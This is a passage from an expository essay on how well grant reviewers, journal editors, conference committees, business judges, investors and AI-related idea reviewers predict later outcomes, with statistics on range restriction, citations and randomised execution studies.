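$$r_{\text{funded}} = \frac{u \, r_{\text{all}}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{\text{all}}^2 + u^2 r_{\text{all}}^2}}$$

where u is the standard deviation of scores among funded applications divided by the standard deviation among all applications. With the same reviewers and the same correlation of 0.40 among all applicants, stricter funding lines have these effects:

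| Share of applicants funded | Correlation among funded projects |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| Top half | 0.25 |
| Top fifth | 0.20 |
| Top tenth | 0.18 |
| Top 4% | 0.16 |

Rejecting half the applicants is enough to cause most of the drop in the observed correlation between scores and results. The recent fall in NIH's success rate would lower that correlation only a little more.

### Working backwards to all applicants

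Someone who knows the correlation among funded projects can run the formula in reverse to estimate it for everyone:

$$r_{\text{all}} = \frac{r_{\text{funded}} / u}{\sqrt{1 - r_{\text{funded}}^2 + r_{\text{funded}}^2 / u^2}}$$

Correcting a correlation of 0.20 with a u of 0.468 gives back 0.40, but this result depends heavily on assumptions about projects that nobody carried out.

The most important assumption is that results improve with scores in a straight line across the whole range, including the part without data. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.088 among grants in the top 20 percentiles. If the quality of applications follows a bell curve and results rise in a straight line with quality, the corrected correlation is about 0.19. If results worsen by the same amount with every percentile point from 0 to 100, it is about 0.41. The second figure is much higher because percentiles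 are spread evenly over all applications, so their standard deviation is about five times as large across the full scale as in the top 20. Reviewers would pick the better of two random applications 56% of the time under the first assumption and 63% under the second.

Li and Agha's results fit the lower figure better, since the association was steepest at the best scores and flattened further down. But even their data included very few grants with scores worse than the 50th percentile, so nobody knows how scores relate to results in that range. Results could fall sharply there if many of the worst applications have flaws that would have ruined the project.

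The correction also assumes that results vary equally at every score, but Gallo and colleagues found that citations varied much more among the better-scored projects. It further assumes that the funder selected on scores alone, but staff at the NIH institutes also picked out applications with poor scores that they thought were promising. They seem to have chosen well, since among the roughly 1% of Li and Agha's grants with percentiles above 50, those with worse scores had more citations. A few well-chosen exceptions like these make the reviewers' scores look less predictive than they were.

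Thorndike's pilots allow a rare check of the correction, because the correlation in the full group is known. Applying the correction to the 0.18 among the top 13% gives about 0.39, well below the actual 0.64. The gap may be partly due to chance, or it may arise because the outcome was only whether someone completed the course. A corrected correlation is therefore a rough estimate that can be too low or too high.

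Which correlation to use depends on the decision. The corrected one is relevant to a funder who wants to know whether reviewers can weed out poor applications, although it is uncertain. If all the applications are in the top fifth, the uncorrected correlation is more useful for choosing among them because it measures how well scores predict results within that range. Correcting it upwards would make the difference between percentiles of 6 and 12 seem more predictive than it is. The reliability figures in the previous section showed a similar pattern, as reviewers' agreement also disappeared once only the best applications remained.

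### What a proper test would need

Besides the missing applicants, Lindner and Nakamura object that projects can change after reviewers score them. Between the review and the award, institutes negotiate with applicants, who may drop a flawed experiment or fix a weakness in the design. The score stays the same, so it applies to the original plan. This probably makes scores look less predictive, since the applications with the most faults have the most room to improve.

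They also object to using citations to measure success. Scientists often cite a paper because it supports their case, and papers with exaggerated results can attract more citations than sounder ones. A reviewer who gives a flashy but unreliable project a low score could be right and still lower the correlation between scores and citations.

Lindner and Nakamura conclude that nobody had yet run an appropriate test. NIH would have to fund projects at random from across the whole range of scores, let them go ahead without changes prompted by the review, and measure their results with something better than citation counts. This would be the ideal experiment, but it would be expensive and would require paying for projects that reviewers thought were bad. If Lindner and Nakamura are right, the existing correlations can't show whether peer review succeeds or fails. Some of the distortions, such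 as the larger budgets for well-scored projects, also make reviewers' scores look more predictive than they are.

NIH is considering a change that could make a partial test possible. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes peer review scores as "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability" and proposes to stop reporting the final score and percentile. Applicants and NIH staff would see only whether an application was in the top quarter, the next quarter, or the half that the panel did not discuss. NIH would still calculate the score to assign the category.

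Many scientists dislike the idea. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) accepts that scores may not distinguish between two applications ranked close together, but points out that they can still distinguish one near the top of a group from one near the bottom. Li and Agha's results support this objection, because scores predicted the most among the very best percentiles and little among percentiles in the twenties, and the top quarter would group these together.

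Hiding the scores from staff would, however, make the scores easier to test. Staff who couldn't see percentiles couldn't fund the top quarter in percentile order or use percentiles to set budgets. Funded projects would be spread more evenly over that quarter, and researchers who later obtained the scores could compare them with results that the scores had influenced less. Staff still wouldn't choose projects at random, since they would read the reviewers' critiques and marks on individual criteria. Researchers would also learn almost nothing about proposals in the bottom half.

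Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, wants NIH to publish the scores of all applications instead, funded and unfunded. Outside researchers could then measure the spread of scores among all applicants, rather than assuming it when they correct for range restriction. They could also follow what rejected applicants did next, but they still wouldn't know what most of the rejected projects would have found.

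## Testing editorial decisions by following rejected papers

Rejected grant proposals rarely lead to results that researchers can check, but a rejected paper is already written, and its authors usually send it to another journal. Researchers can find it there years later, count its citations and compare it with the papers the first journal accepted. They need the first journal's confidential records to do this, and few journals share such records.

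An editor first reads each manuscript and may reject it immediately (a *desk rejection*). Otherwise the editor sends it to referees, experts who recommend whether the journal should publish it. Both steps involve advance judgements, and the most selective journals reject most manuscripts at the first step. Editors at *Science* desk-rejected about 80% of submissions received between 2015 and 2020, according to the University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends top science journals*.

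### The 14 papers that three medical journals missed

In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *The BMJ* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the other 946 were later published elsewhere. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the accepted papers received more citations on average than the rejected ones. Papers rejected after peer review also received more citations than those rejected without it. On average, then, both the initial screening and the decisions after review favoured papers that were later cited more.

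Referees' scores predicted citations only weakly. *What does peer review know?*, Clancy's review of this literature, describes a subset of papers with at least two scores. Among the 89 that the journals reviewed and rejected, papers with better scores received somewhat more citations. The same was true of the 40 accepted papers, but that group was too small to rule out chance.

The study's best-known finding is that the journals rejected all 14 of the papers that went on to receive the most citations, 12 of them without review. The journals published only 62 of the 819 papers that eventually appeared anywhere, so a lottery that chose 62 of them would have included about one of the top 15 on average. They also accepted one, the fifteenth, so they did about as well as a lottery on these papers. But 15 papers are weak evidence either way, because journals that were twice as likely as a lottery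 to accept a future top paper would still reject all of the top 14 about one time in ten.

In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, a reply on *The BMJ*'s blog, Bloom (2014) wrote that the journal's editors choose papers for clinical impact and breadth of interest and don't try to select for citations. An excellent laboratory study may belong in a different journal, in which case rejecting it isn't a mistake.

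### Publication itself brings citations

Citation comparisons favor accepted papers, because a prominent journal brings a paper more readers and rejection delays publication. *Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine* reports that 80 of the 110 papers the journal published in 2013 received more than five citations between January 2014 and January 2015, compared with 13 of the 485 rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. But the rejected papers had taken about seven months on average to come out after rejection, so many had little time to collect citations.

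Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, dealt with prominence by comparing papers within the journal that finally published them. They asked authors about the history of 10,580 papers in 146 ecology journals. When authors moved a rejected paper to a journal of similar standing, it received 16% fewer citations than the typical paper there that no journal had rejected. Both papers had the same journal's name on them and came out in the same year, so the first editor had probably noticed a real weakness. Papers that moved to a somewhat less prominent journal did as well as their new neighbours. (Only about a quarter of the authors replied, and where Paine and Fox could check against journals' own figures, authors had reported too few rejections.)

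Rejected papers sometimes end up in more prominent journals. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* followed papers that the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* had turned down. More than half of them later appeared in journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. Only 38% of those received more citations than the original journal's average for the year. This is weaker evidence for the journal's decisions than it seems, because a few highly cited papers pull up a journal's average and most of its own papers fall below it.

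### What economics referees and editors know

The most detailed evidence comes from economics, where authors usually post drafts online long before publication, so other economists can cite a draft whether or not a journal accepts it. In *What do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2017) were therefore able to count citations for almost 30,000 submissions to four leading journals.

They found that referees' recommendations strongly predicted later citations. A typical paper had about 6 citations when two referees both recommended rejection, about 12 when one recommended rejection and the other strongly recommended inviting a revision, and about 30 when both strongly recommended inviting a revision. (These figures are averages taken on a nearly logarithmic scale and converted back into citations.) The average of the referees' recommendations captured most of their predictive value, even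 though two referees' recommendations for the same paper had a correlation of only about 0.25.

Editors followed the referees closely. They invited a revision for about a quarter of papers when both referees recommended "weak revise", and for at least 80% when both recommended "revise". They also gave each level of recommendation nearly as much weight as its link with citations justified. For example, papers rated "revise" were cited much more than those rated "weak revise" and were much more likely to receive an invitation, while papers rated "accept" differed little from those rated "strong revise" in either respect.

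Editors knew something beyond what was in the referees' recommendations. Among papers with similar recommendations, authors and fields, those that editors asked authors to revise received about twice as many citations as those they rejected. That implies a correlation of about 0.2 between citations and whatever the editors had noticed. Some of the gap could come from publication itself, so Card and DellaVigna also looked at papers from 2012 and 2013 alone, most of which were still unpublished when they counted citations in 2015. Among these, the gap was about 35% and the correlation was 0.13. Publication may therefore explain up to half of the editors' apparent skill.

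A second check compared only rejected papers, so neither group had the benefit of publication in the journal. Among papers with similar authors and fields, those that editors sent to referees and then rejected had about 80% more citations than those they desk-rejected. The editor's private impression when deciding whether to desk-reject a paper correlated with citations at about 0.32. So an editor's quick reading can help predict citations, at least when the submissions range from very good to very bad.

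In later work on editorial delays, Card, DellaVigna and colleagues estimated that when editors delay a decision, they learn only a modest amount while they wait, and what they learn hardly improves their decisions.

Referees and editors both underestimated papers by well-published authors. Among papers with equal recommendations, those by authors with at least eight recent articles in good journals received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none. Editors corrected for only about a fifth of this gap. Papers by well-published authors that editors desk-rejected often received more citations than papers by newcomers that they sent to referees. Combining the referees' recommendations with the author's record would predict citations better than using the recommendations alone.

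### Asking editors to guess the citations

Editors may predict citations poorly because they are not usually asked to. In *Evaluation of Editors' Abilities to Estimate Citation Potential of Research Manuscripts*, Schroter, Weber and colleagues asked ten editors at *The BMJ* to do so. Before meetings in 2015 and 2016, the editors independently guessed how many citations each manuscript would receive by the end of the calendar year after publication. They chose between none, fewer than 10, 10 to 17 (about average for the journal) and more than 17. The study covered 530 manuscripts, of which 508 later appeared in a journal.

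The editors chose the right category for between 31% and 54% of manuscripts, and only one of the ten was right more than half the time. In fact, 57% of the papers received fewer than 10 citations. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have been right almost 57% of the time and beaten every editor. (The figure is slightly lower than 57% because papers with no citations had their own category.)

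Still, every editor tended to guess higher for papers that received more citations. Part of the problem was calibration, which a reminder of how few papers reach 10 citations might have improved. The editors were also weak at telling more-cited papers from less-cited ones. Agreement between their guesses and the results ranged from 0.02 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Screening had made the task harder by removing the manuscripts that were easiest to dismiss before the rest went to referees.

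The papers *The BMJ* accepted had a median of 12 citations, compared with 5 for those it rejected. Publication in the journal presumably caused some of that difference.

### Two committees for the same papers

Journals don't let authors submit a paper to two of them at once, so it's hard to see whether other editors would have decided differently. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tested this in 2014. Its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

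The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other accepted only about half, compared with about a quarter if they had chosen at random. The estimate of one half is imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 45 of these papers, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 38% to a little over 60%.

The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. If each average came from three reviewers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of just under 0.30 for one reviewer, close to the figure for NIH applications across the full range of quality. Cortes and Lawrence's statistical model gives about 0.50 for one reviewer, which would imply 0.75 for the average of three. They treat their two results as consistent, but the lower estimate seems safer because it comes from committees that worked separately.

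Seven years later, they compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05 (with citations on a logarithmic scale), which was indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests that the low correlation for accepted papers is probably due to range restriction, which can account for part of the gap between accepted and rejected papers. If scores predicted citations equally well at every level, and the conference accepted the top quarter of papers by score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would imply about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so chance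 could just about explain the rest of the gap.

Larger samples support this reading. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, compared review scores with citations for thousands of accepted papers. The correlations were 0.09 to 0.10 for NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, and 0.12 to 0.19 for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2023. At these correlations, the higher-scored of two accepted papers has more citations 53% to 56% of the time. The 2014 scores probably did contain a little information about which accepted papers would do well, but 414 papers were too few to show it.

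The NeurIPS reviewers also answered two other questions, and both answers predicted citations better than the main score did. Among accepted papers, their answers on whether a paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then found easier to use and cite.

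Authors may predict their papers' citations better than reviewers do. At another machine-learning conference, ICML, 1,342 researchers ranked their own submissions in 2023. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that the papers authors ranked first received twice as many citations over 16 months as those they ranked last, among both accepted and rejected papers. The rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did. Authors may have caused some of this themselves, since they can promote a favourite paper and build on it. *Rejoinder* (2026), a reply to comments on the ICML experiment, also warns that authors may be too optimistic about their own papers or answer strategically.

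Short follow-ups like this one depend on complete citation records. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) counted citations twice for the same 123 papers, with the same 12-month cutoff. The share of papers with no citations fell from 57% in the first count to 8% in the second, because the database had been slow to index recent work. Two ways of reviewing papers looked equally good at predicting citations in the first count, but not in the second.

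### Do citations measure merit?

One objection to all these results is that citations measure attention. Scientists cite famous colleagues, fashionable topics and convenient methods, and they sometimes cite a paper to say it is wrong. According to *Useless Peer Review?*, an article in The Scientist, Adam Eyre-Walker and Nina Stoletzki studied more than 6,000 papers that experts had rated after publication. They concluded that citations and the experts' ratings were both poor measures of merit.

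One reply is that referees and citations err in different ways. A referee who misreads a proof doesn't cause strangers to ignore the paper five years later. Unrelated errors like this weaken a correlation but can't create one. Suppose referees' marks have a correlation of 0.4 with a paper's true merit, and citations have one of 0.5. If the errors are unrelated, marks and citations will have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. Someone who saw only the 0.20 would think the referees half as good as they were. (Nobody knows the real figure for citations and merit, so this can't serve as a correction.)

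The reply fails if both kinds of error have a common cause, such as an author's fame. In economics, fame doesn't seem to explain the correlation between referees' recommendations and citations. The referees Card and DellaVigna studied were harder on well-published authors than the citations warranted. Adjusting for authors' records, the number of authors and the field weakened the correlation by only about 15%.

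Card and DellaVigna also checked whether well-published authors receive more citations than their papers deserve. They asked economists to compare pairs of papers from top journals, one by well-published authors and one by authors with few recent publications, and to say what their citation ratio should be. On average, the ratios they gave would reduce the well-published authors' advantage by only 2%. This suggests that referees were holding these authors to a higher standard. However, the economists could see the actual citation counts, which may have drawn their answers closer to the actual ratios.

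Card, DellaVigna and colleagues found in *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* that papers by women received about 25% more citations than similar papers by men that referees had rated the same. If citations are the fairer measure of quality, the referees held women's papers to a higher standard.

Other factors that could raise both scores and citations, such as clear writing or a fashionable topic, are harder to rule out. Hoepner and colleagues split the ICLR papers from 2023 by field and found that the correlation between scores and citations grew stronger in some fields and disappeared in others. Fashionable topics could therefore make reviewers look less skilled than they are in some comparisons and more skilled in others.

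The correlation can also disappear when a different outcome is measured. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) analysed ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 using a measure of disruptiveness, which is meant to capture how far a paper turns later research in a new direction. Review scores had almost no correlation with disruptiveness. About 10.3% of rejected papers and 9.5% of accepted ones were in the most disruptive tenth. Reviewers may be unable to recognise disruptive papers, or the measure may not capture anything they ought to reward.

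Some reviewers aren't trying to predict impact. Clancy describes a study of 167 articles that the *American Sociological Review* published in the 1970s. It found no significant link between reviewers' scores and citations, though a study that small would fail to detect a correlation of 0.1 about three times in four. The reviews mostly discussed whether the argument was sound, and few commented on the choice of topic.

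### How editors can be right on average and miss the best papers

Editors who do better than chance on average can still reject most of the papers that later become famous. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers and accepts the 60 it rates highest, about the same share as in the medical study. The table shows what happens if ratings and the logarithm of citations both follow bell curves.

| Correlation between ratings and results | Accepted papers that beat a typical rejected one | Of the 15 most successful papers, number accepted |
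|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 5.5 |

If editors' ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with papers' later success, about three-quarters of the accepted papers do better than a typical rejected one. The editors look competent by that measure, but they reject 12 of the 15 most successful papers. A paper needs an exceptional rating to get one of the 60 places, and at this correlation even the most successful papers are expected to be rated only modestly above average. With a correlation of 0.5, the journal still rejects more than nine of the 15.

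The three medical journals accepted only one of the top 15 papers. Editors whose judgements had a correlation of 0.3 with the papers' later success would do that badly about one time in six, so the result can be explained without assuming that editors are especially bad at recognizing great work.

*B* (2016), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, notes Siler, Lee and Bero's suggestion that policies which raise the average quality of published work may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding papers. A referee who looks for faults will find more of them in an unfamiliar method. But Card and DellaVigna found no sign of a bias against outstanding papers in economics. Referees' recommendations and authors' records predicted whether a paper would be among the most cited in almost the same proportions as they predicted its average citations. Their "most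 cited" group was about as large as the share of papers that editors invited authors to revise, between 4% and 12% depending on the journal, so they could still have missed a bias against the rarest successes.

These mistakes do less harm when journals make them than when funders do, because authors can submit a rejected paper to another journal. According to Clancy, the highly cited papers that the medical journals rejected all appeared elsewhere within 500 days.

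## Testing judgements of plans by carrying the plans out

A referee judges a finished paper, but someone reading a business plan or a research idea has to imagine what will happen when people try to carry it out. Because the result also depends on how well people execute the plan and on events outside anyone's control, a judge can be right about the plan and still be wrong about its result.

In the studies below, only one team carried out each plan, so a low correlation between judgements and results could mean that the experts misjudged the plans or that execution varied a lot. A study could measure how much execution matters by giving each plan to two teams working separately and comparing their results.

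### Business plans in Nigeria

YouWiN! was a competition for Nigerians aged 40 or younger who wanted to start or expand a business. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) followed people who entered in 2011. A basic screening cut 23,844 applications to 6,000, and 4,517 applicants then submitted detailed plans averaging 13,000 words. Twenty judges who knew Nigerian business scored the anonymised plans out of 100 on ten criteria, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each.

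The organisers gave 1,200 entrants grants averaging almost $50,000. They chose 480 winners by score and drew the other 720 at random from the remaining semi-finalists. Many plans with good scores therefore received no money, and the researchers could still see what became of those businesses, which is rarely possible with rejected grant proposals. They analysed winners and non-winners separately so that the effect of the grants wouldn't be mistaken for accurate judging.

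The scores predicted almost nothing about how the businesses were doing three years later. Among non-winners, higher scores were associated with slightly worse survival, employment, sales and profits, but none of these associations was distinguishable from zero. Among winners, businesses with higher scores had more employees, but they had also received larger grants, and the association was no longer significant after adjusting for grant size. Each group contained more than 1,050 businesses, enough to detect a correlation of 0.1 about nine times in ten.

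Range restriction is a poor explanation for the judges' failure. The first screening had removed three-quarters of applicants, but the judges still saw large differences among the remaining plans, and non-winners' scores ran from 2 to 73. Even the plans they thought terrible did no worse than the others. Simple statistical models did better than the judges even without applicants' age and gender, so the judges didn't fail only because they couldn't see those facts.

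Unreliable marking is harder to rule out. A second team re-marked 204 plans, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original judges' average. This shows the two teams were about equally generous, but they could still have disagreed about most of the plans.

Facts about the applicant were more informative than the plan. For 67% of non-winners, a short test of abstract reasoning correctly predicted whether they would be in business three years later. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 59%, and the judges' scores did no better. The owner's ability to manage was the only one of the judges' ten criteria that predicted all four outcomes among non-winners. Among winners it predicted none of them, perhaps because a large grant can make up for weak management.

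The judges did slightly better at spotting the most successful businesses. The tenth of businesses they scored highest included 13% to 16% of those that ended up in the top tenth for employment or profits, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The Nigerian result may not hold everywhere. McKenzie and Sansone cite a competition in Ghana where judges' scores did have some predictive power.

### A venture fund's first scores

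Professional investors have more at stake than competition judges, and they meet the founders. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) uses the records of a successful venture capital firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. The firm's partners scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual return was 0.1. Companies that performed extremely well had received about the same spread of scores as those that failed.

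This matters a great deal in venture capital because a few investments produce much of the money. Kerr and colleagues estimate that 55% of American start-ups that first received venture funding between 1985 and 2009 ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the total return.

The fund's records cover only companies it chose to back, so range restriction is severe. Lyonnet and Stern (2025) cite figures showing that the average venture capital firm considers two hundred ventures and invests in four. If this fund was equally selective and invested strictly in order of score, a correlation of 0.1 among its investments would imply about 0.29 among all the ventures it considered. The partners may therefore have been reasonably good at rejecting weak ventures, even though their scores hardly separated the ones they liked. (This correction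 depends on the same doubtful assumptions as the one for grants.)

Investors' scores may also depend on how they are collected. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025) found that at a large American start-up accelerator, a partner's rating of the same applicant could differ by up to 25% depending on whether the partner was judging alone.

### Inventions in Canada

Experts did much better in a Canadian programme that assessed inventions for a fee. An analyst, typically an engineer, spent five to seven hours on each idea and rated it on 37 features, such as how well it worked and what the tooling would cost. The analyst then chose an overall grade, from A (recommended for development) to E (strongly advised to stop), and discussed it with colleagues before they agreed on a final grade. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success of New Product Ideas* (Åstebro and Koehler,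 2007) compared these grades with inventors' later reports of whether they had sold the product. Of 559 ideas assessed between 1989 and 1993, 60 had reached the market.

| Grade | Ideas | Share that reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% |
| B | 38 | 24% |
| C | 82 | 20% |
| D | 341 | 4% |
| E | 70 | 1% |

These figures give an AUC of 0.81. When Åstebro and Koehler counted A, B and C as predictions of success and D and E as predictions of failure, the correlation with the outcome was 0.38.

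The analysts were worse at telling successes from failures in a second sample of 465 ideas, assessed between 1994 and 2001. The published figures imply an AUC of about 0.60 and a correlation of about 0.15. By then the analysts had almost stopped using the extreme grades, giving only two As and six Es. They gave a D to 383 ideas, including 26 of the 40 that reached the market. Yet the share of correct predictions rose from 79% to 81%, because the analysts predicted failure more often and most inventions fail.

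Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, found that a simple model that counted an idea's good and bad features separately correctly predicted 86% of outcomes in new cases. The model describes the experts' reasoning impressively well, but always predicting failure would have been right slightly more often, because about nine in ten ideas in the programme never reached the market.

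Inventors also saw their grades, which may have influenced the results. An inventor who received an E might have given up on an idea that would have sold. There is still some evidence that the grades contained real information. Among inventions that reached the market, the median return was 26% for those with an A or B, −13% for those with a C and −29% for the few with a D. If the grades had only discouraged people, there would be no obvious reason for returns to differ by grade among these inventions, although inventors with poor grades may have invested less in their products.

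### Judgements that founders never saw

A mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offers a cleaner test, because the founders it helped didn't know what the experts thought of their ventures. Staff wrote a short summary of each new venture in a standard format and sent it to the service's mentors, usually more than 100 experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Each mentor decided from the summary alone whether to offer to work with the founders. The founders never learned how many mentors had offered, and the service normally gave each venture two to four to start with, regardless of the number of offers.

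*Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) studied 652 of these ventures, about 22% of which eventually had regular sales. Ventures that drew one standard deviation more interest from mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to reach regular sales, after adjusting for other features of the venture. This is a correlation of roughly 0.09, about the same as for NIH grant scores. It is modest for the combined opinion of so many people, though the mentors were choosing whom to work with, which isn't quite the same as predicting success.

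The results behind this average differed between industries. Mentors' interest predicted success for ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, especially if the venture was based on academic research or had applied to protect its intellectual property. For consumer products, consumer websites and business software, the association was weak and could have been due to chance. The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), reports the same difference in an analysis of 537 ventures and 251 experts.

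In the 2015 analysis, much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. Scott and colleagues don't conclude that specialists are worse judges, since there were few of them for any one venture. They suggest that the mentors predicted well collectively because there were many of them, with varied backgrounds.

### Giving researchers ideas at random

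Research ideas allow a stronger test, because an experimenter can decide who carries out which idea. The ideas for this test came from an earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). More than 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, were recruited to write ideas and to review others without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reviewers judged the AI system's ideas to be more novel than the experts' ideas, though slightly less feasible.

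Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested those judgements in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* by having 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea from it, without being told whether it came from a human or an AI. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and could change experimental details but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

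The researchers were assigned ideas at random. If they had chosen their own, the best of them might have picked the ideas that sounded most promising and worked hardest on those, so a highly rated idea could have succeeded because of who took it up. With random assignment, the two groups differ in skill and enthusiasm only by chance. They did differ somewhat, as researchers spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea. But the final reviewers thought that both groups had followed their ideas about equally faithfully and written code of equal quality.

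The table shows average scores out of 10, before and after the work.

| | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure, and their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The human ideas ended up with higher scores, but when each idea is counted once, the difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer ones have surpassed, so the experiment can't show how good AI ideas are now. It is more useful as evidence about reviewers, because many experts had independently preferred the AI ideas, and the advantage they saw disappeared once the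 ideas were carried out. Adding more reviewers would not remove a shared error of this kind.

Si and colleagues also compared each idea's scores before and after it was carried out. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. With so few ideas, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6 for the human ideas and about −0.5 to 0.3 for the AI ideas. These results are consistent with either no predictive validity or a moderate amount.

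The final measure was again an expert rating, so the study doesn't show which ideas other scientists would have found useful. But the second set of reviewers had far more evidence, especially about effectiveness, which they judged from the experimental results. Shared tastes would have raised the correlation between the two sets of reviewers' scores, so they can't explain why it was low, though disagreement among the reviewers could partly explain it.

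### What the first reviewers missed

Changes made during execution explain little of why scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. Researchers made about three changes to each idea, mostly to datasets, prompts and the models they tested. The most damaging change was replacing human evaluation with automatic scoring, which they did for six AI ideas to save time and money. A reviewer criticised at least one of the resulting papers for this. But when Si and colleagues left out these six ideas, scores still fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

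The comments suggest a different explanation. The first reviewers often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers who saw the results noticed that a method barely improved on a simpler one, took too many resources to run or had never been compared with a strong alternative.

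Experts could have caught some of these problems earlier. One AI idea called for a dataset that didn't exist, which a reviewer could have discovered with a quick search. But even a careful reader may have no way to tell whether a new way of prompting a model beats the old one without trying it.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Reviewers might predict results better if asked which idea will work instead of how good each idea is. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this with pairs of methods that published papers had compared on the same tasks. The method that won on more of the tasks counted as the better one.

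Wen and colleagues asked 25 NLP researchers to judge 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five researchers voting on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Even the most accurate researchers on each topic, picked after the results were in, reached only 60%. With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be between about 35% and 63%. The researchers spent an average of only nine minutes on each pair, and Wen and colleagues describe the pairs as a challenging selection.

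On average, each researcher agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which is not much above chance. Each person's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding relevant papers. It was right about 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), seven more than the experts. On the full test of 1,585 pairs it reached 77%. Before training, the same model scored about 52% even with the search tool. (Wen and colleagues asked each model twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and marked it wrong if its answer changed. Untrained models may therefore have known a little more than their scores suggest.)

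Published papers are an easier test than real planning, because researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old one. A model could score well just by recognising which method was new. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won, but they couldn't rule out other shortcuts. They also tested the model on 33 comparisons from the unpublished projects in Si and colleagues' experiment, and it was right 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 12, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence.

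Later work has extended the approach without settling how useful it is. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained smaller models on results from public leaderboards, and they matched or beat leading general-purpose models. The study covered only NLP and didn't test whether using such a model to choose ideas leads to better research. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (October 2026) still lists predicting execution results as an open problem.

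### Why some plans are easier to judge

These studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause, but the experts seem to have done best when a plan contained something they could check by reading it. The Canadian analysts reserved an E for ideas with obvious technical flaws that they thought nobody could fix, and only one of the 70 ideas with that grade in the first sample reached the market. They usually gave a D to ideas too similar to existing products, which they could look up. They were much less reliable when they found nothing wrong, as 103 of the 148 ideas with a C or better never sold.

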